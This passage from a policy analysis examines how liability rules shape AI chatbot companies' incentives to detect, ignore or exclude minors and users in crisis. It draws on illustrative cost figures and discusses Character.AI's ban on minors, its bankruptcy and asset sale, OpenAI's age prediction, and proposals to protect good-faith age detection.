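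False alarms do the most harm when the operator contacts someone other than the user. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a frightened person who has done nothing wrong, and the encounter can become dangerous. The user might spend three days in a hospital, lose a job or face questions in a custody dispute. An abusive husband could learn from the operator's call that his wife is planning to leave. Users who hear about such cases, including those a good reply would have helped, may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

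OpenAI's stated practice reflects some of these concerns. According to *Family of FSU Mass Shooting Victim Sues OpenAI*, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." Like California's 1985 statute, that standard requires much more than a worrying pattern, although it does not mention an identifiable victim. A court that recognized a duty to alert would probably do so first in a similar case, where someone at the company had read a specific threat and believed it.

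Under *Bellah*, an operator is unlikely to have a duty to alert a suicidal adult's relatives, even when the risk is clear. It could instead let adults name a trusted contact in advance and decide what would justify a message. A mistaken alert would then do less harm, because the user would have chosen who receives it. But an operator that offered this service and ran it badly could be liable for breaching a duty it had voluntarily taken on.

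## What each liability rule rewards: detecting, ignoring or excluding

An operator that never offers crisis alerts cannot be liable for running them badly. Age inference creates a similar problem, because an operator that looks for children may produce evidence that it found them. The operator can detect and protect children, ignore them, or try to exclude them. Which choice is cheapest depends partly on how the law treats what the operator knows.

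### An invented example

Suppose an operator can remove all risk of liability by spending $15 million a year to detect and protect its child users. If it ignores them, it risks a $300 million judgment. Ignoring them is cheaper as long as the yearly chance of that judgment is below 5%, because 5% of $300 million is $15 million.

Under a strict actual-knowledge rule, a plaintiff must prove that the company was aware of particular children, which is hard if it never looked. If the chance of a judgment is 1%, the expected loss is $3 million, and the company saves $12 million by ignoring children. If a constructive-knowledge rule raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $60 million, and detection is $45 million cheaper.

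Now suppose liability doesn't depend on what the company knows, and the chance of a judgment is 30%, for an expected loss of $90 million. The company could avoid liability without a detector by treating every user as a child. If that would drive away $40 million in adult business, a detector is worth buying because it lets the company lift the restrictions for adults. California's SB 1119 gives operators roughly this choice.

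A company that excludes children still has to detect them. Suppose detection accounts for $5 million of the $15 million and safeguards for the other $10 million. A company that bars children saves the $10 million but loses the profit it made from them and from adults it bars by mistake. Exclusion costs less than safeguards if that lost profit is below $10 million. Under an actual-knowledge rule, however, the company may need only a line in its terms of service barring children, which costs almost nothing.

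Steven Shavell, a law and economics scholar, analyzed how liability rules affect the incentive to learn about risks in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). A company that must pay for harm regardless of what it knew has good reason to investigate a risk whenever the information is worth its cost. Under negligence, its incentive depends on whether courts also consider if it should have investigated the risk.

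The example shows only what is cheapest for the company. Detection is worthwhile for society if it prevents more harm than it causes, including harm to adults it misidentifies. Even if detection prevented only $2 million in harm, the constructive-knowledge rule would still give the company a financial reason to spend $15 million on it.

### When a detector becomes evidence

A company that detects vulnerable users can still be liable. Classifiers miss children, safeguards fail, and the detector's flags stay in records that a plaintiff's lawyers can demand. Even a careful test of how many children it misses can hurt the company in court, because the test shows the company knew about the misses.

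If detection changes only the chance of a judgment, it is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by more than five percentage points. The chances in this table are also invented.

| Rule | Chance of judgment if the company ignores children | Expected cost of ignoring | Chance of judgment with a detector | Expected cost of detecting, including the $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 1% | $3 million | 4% | $27 million |
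| Constructive knowledge | 20% | $60 million | 8% | $39 million |
| Knowledge does not matter | 30% | $90 million | 10% | $45 million |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, the detector increases the risk of a judgment, because a flag can give a plaintiff proof they would otherwise lack. Ignoring children is now $24 million cheaper than detecting them, rather than $12 million. Under constructive knowledge, detection still pays, but only if the detector and safeguards work fairly well. If they reduced the chance of a judgment only from 20% to 16%, detecting would cost $63 million, and ignoring the children would be cheaper.

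Wendy Wagner described a similar incentive in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who think a chemical made them ill need scientific evidence that it did, and the manufacturer is often best placed to produce that evidence. A manufacturer that skips the research is therefore harder to sue.

A chatbot company can't avoid all such evidence, because it learns about its users by running its business. The Information reported that Character.AI's interim chief executive told staff in September 2024 that usage had slowed partly because of the back-to-school season. That remark would help show that the company could foresee harm to young people, even though it doesn't identify any child.

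### Character.AI's ban on minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these users to two hours of chat a day, then reduce the limit until the cutoff on November 25. Minors could still create stories and videos.

The company's explanations varied. It cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* reports that the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing and pointed to research on chatbots' psychological effects. Based on the example, we would expect a company facing negligence and product liability suits to consider excluding children, but that does not prove Anand's explanation wrong.

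The ban's effectiveness depended on how accurately the company knew users' ages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that the ban covered only users the company correctly identified as minors, and that users could get around it. Citing a complaint by Kentucky, they also wrote that more than 2.1 million of the company's US accounts had a declared age under 18. Character.AI could exclude those users without inferring their age, but it needed age inference or verification to find minors who had claimed to be adults.

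### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The public evidence suggests that its main problem was the cost of running the service. According to a declaration by its new chief executive, Colin Adams, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It would have lost money that year even without salaries or legal fees. By August 2026, it was losing $8–9 million a month.

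Character.ai told the court that potential litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement" had contributed to its cash shortage. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The ban may have contributed too, since Anand expected some users to leave, but published accounts of the filings do not list it as a cause. The company was also in difficulty before the ban. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that it was already considering a sale or new funding while California was still debating SB 243. The company's collapse is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot company can't survive without minors.

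### What insolvency does to deterrence

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this weakens the incentive to take care. If the operator in the example has only $50 million in assets, a 20% chance of a $300 million judgment costs it at most $10 million on average. Detection costs $15 million, so ignoring children is cheaper even under the constructive-knowledge rule. The operator would need at least $75 million in assets for the threat of a judgment to make detection worthwhile.

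Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. When a company's debts already consume most of its assets, its owners have little left to lose from a judgment.

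Bankruptcy can also separate a product from the claims against it. In a *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI announced a plan to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the extent the law allows. In such a sale, the buyer generally gets the business without the seller's old debts. The proceeds usually go first to secured creditors and the costs of the bankruptcy, and people with other claims against the seller share what is left. An injured user who had not yet settled might win a lawsuit and still collect very little.

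The company announced the winning bids on December 2 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the platform. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was in cash. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

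Forty attorneys general asked for nine conditions on any sale of Character.ai, including age checks that don't rely only on a user's stated birth date. The draft contract for bidders contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The buyer would be responsible for its own conduct after the sale, but it could reverse Character.ai's ban on minors, which the states described as voluntary.

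A solvent partner can restore some deterrence. Google was a defendant in *Garcia* alongside Character Technologies. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google had made a $2.7 billion deal with the startup weeks before Garcia sued. Families who settled with both companies did not have to depend on the financially weaker company alone. Laws that require safeguards, such as New York's, also help because a regulator can enforce them before anyone is hurt.

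### OpenAI's choice, and the evidence on retention

OpenAI chose to detect minors. It announced its age-prediction plan in September 2025, less than a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to put "safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens." The timing fits the prediction that negligence and product liability encourage detection. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to distinguish adults from minors, because it wanted to offer erotica to verified adults.

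OpenAI apparently flags users only as under 18, and COPPA's actual-knowledge test rewards that design. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose it for this reason. Its terms already exclude children under 13, so it may have seen no need for a separate under-13 category.

A company could also avoid knowledge by keeping fewer chats or deleting them sooner. No major chatbot developer is publicly known to have done so to avoid learning users' ages. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who let it train models on their chats. Data has commercial value, so companies have a reason to keep it even if the law rewards knowing less. A company that did shorten retention might be doing so to protect privacy or comply with COPPA's limits on keeping children's data, rather than to avoid knowledge.

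The most direct evidence that legal risk discourages detection is still the Meta employee's memo about the incentive for "not knowing," though it is only one person's explanation.

### What stronger detection costs users

Adults whom a classifier mistakes for minors lose features until they prove their age, and some will not want to. YouTube, which also estimates ages, lets misclassified users prove their age with a government ID, a credit card or a selfie. Someone who has no ID and distrusts face scans may accept the restrictions or leave.

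The operator bears only part of this burden. In the example, reducing the chance of the $300 million judgment by one percentage point is worth $3 million to the operator. If each false flag costs it $5 in support and lost business, it would accept up to 600,000 false flags a year for that reduction. Wrongly flagged adults have no comparable way to make the operator account for their inconvenience, so a rule that penalizes only the failure to detect children will tend to produce thresholds that flag too many adults.

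Detection also creates more data. Cooley's *Navigating the Age Assurance Maze*, a law firm's account of an FTC workshop, suggests that inferring age is easier on users than checking IDs but raises concerns about accuracy and identifiers that companies can link to a person. Checking IDs may be more accurate but carries the greatest privacy risk, especially if dozens of services each do it separately. The NYU center worries that smaller AI companies will be tempted to use age-check data for advertising, because they need the money more than OpenAI does.

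When a company fails, such data can be put up for sale, as happened in the Character.AI auction. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the planned sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the data included risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The states objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). A business that a suicidal user has never heard of could therefore acquire a score that a company created to protect that user.

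Character.AI answered that it would not transfer any accounts of users under 18, and that the buyer would continue to run the platform. But Character.AI can leave out only the minors it has identified. The states had argued that it had probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adults', so better age detection would have protected more children's chats from the sale.

People in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Suppose 1,000 people in danger confide in a chatbot, and careful replies help 100 of them (10%). Suppose also that alerting family or police would raise the success rate to 30% among those who kept confiding. Alerts would then help more people overall only if fewer than two-thirds of the 1,000 stopped confiding. The real percentages are unknown, and this calculation leaves out the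 harm from false alarms.

Research on therapists suggests that a duty to warn could backfire. Griffin Edwards compared US states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims, as in *Tarasoff*, increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, but Edwards could not tell which from his data. A single comparison of states is limited evidence, and people may treat a chatbot differently from a therapist.

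### Protecting good-faith detection

One remedy is to promise operators that honest efforts to identify children will not count against them. According to Cooley, companies have long wanted the FTC to confirm that they can use children's data to build detectors without becoming liable. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told the workshop that COPPA should not impede age verification. The FTC's enforcement promise and the states' release for Meta each provide part of this protection.

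Congress once solved a similar problem for websites. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because Prodigy moderated them. An earlier court had refused to hold CompuServe liable for material it did not review. Services therefore seemed safer if they didn't review posts, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to change that. But courts read the law to protect services that ignored harmful posts as well as those that tried to remove them.

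Protection for age detection should therefore cover honest mistakes but not a company's failure to act on its own reliable flags. This protection would not be enough under an actual-knowledge rule, because even if it removed all the liability that comes with detection, the company in the example would still pay $15 million to detect children and only $3 million to ignore them.

### Requiring reasonable care

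The "fairly implied" test in the Senate versions of COPPA 2.0 and KOSA would make it more expensive for companies to ignore signs that a user is a child. In *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard*, the libertarian Reason Foundation objects that the bills specify the penalty for doing too little but not what would be enough. It expects companies to respond by collecting more data from everyone. KOSA would have the FTC issue guidance on signs of age, but that guidance would not be binding.

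The objection has some support in law and economics. Richard Craswell and John Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take too much care, though it can also lead them to take too little. A company facing a $300 million judgment might well take too much. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by combining a reasonable-care rule with protection for companies that meet published accuracy standards and delete age-check data promptly. The NYU center's proposed outside audits of age prediction would help show whether a company had met the accuracy standards.

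### Age signals and easier verification

Device signals, such as those California's AB 1043 requires, would make detection cheaper. In the example, a free and accurate signal would eliminate the $5 million detection cost, leaving $10 million for safeguards. Louisiana, Texas and Utah have also passed laws requiring app stores to check users' ages, although a federal court blocked the Texas law in December 2025 and the case went to appeal. FTC commissioner Mark Meador supports a related approach, letting people verify their age once and reuse the result across services.

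These systems would spare adults repeated ID checks, but they would fail when a child uses a parent's phone or when someone enters the wrong age. They also do not identify adults in crisis. An operator would still need its own distress classifier and a way to correct a wrong age signal.

The Reason Foundation would keep the actual-knowledge test and make verification easier. NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed moving to constructive knowledge. The foundation's approach avoids pressuring every website to profile its users, but it would encourage detection only if verification became very cheap. In the example, the cost of detecting and protecting children would have to fall from $15 million to below $3 million, even if detection removed all liability. Most of that $15 million pays for safeguards, which easier verification would not make cheaper.

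The foundation also says a platform has actual knowledge only when someone directly tells it that a user is under 13. Under the FTC's broader reading, which includes age inference, keeping the actual-knowledge test would not remove the risk that a detector could be used as evidence against its owner.

Before Congress changes the standard, the foundation wants the FTC to study how accurate existing age tools are, what data they collect and how companies correct their mistakes. Such a study would be useful under any of these rules.
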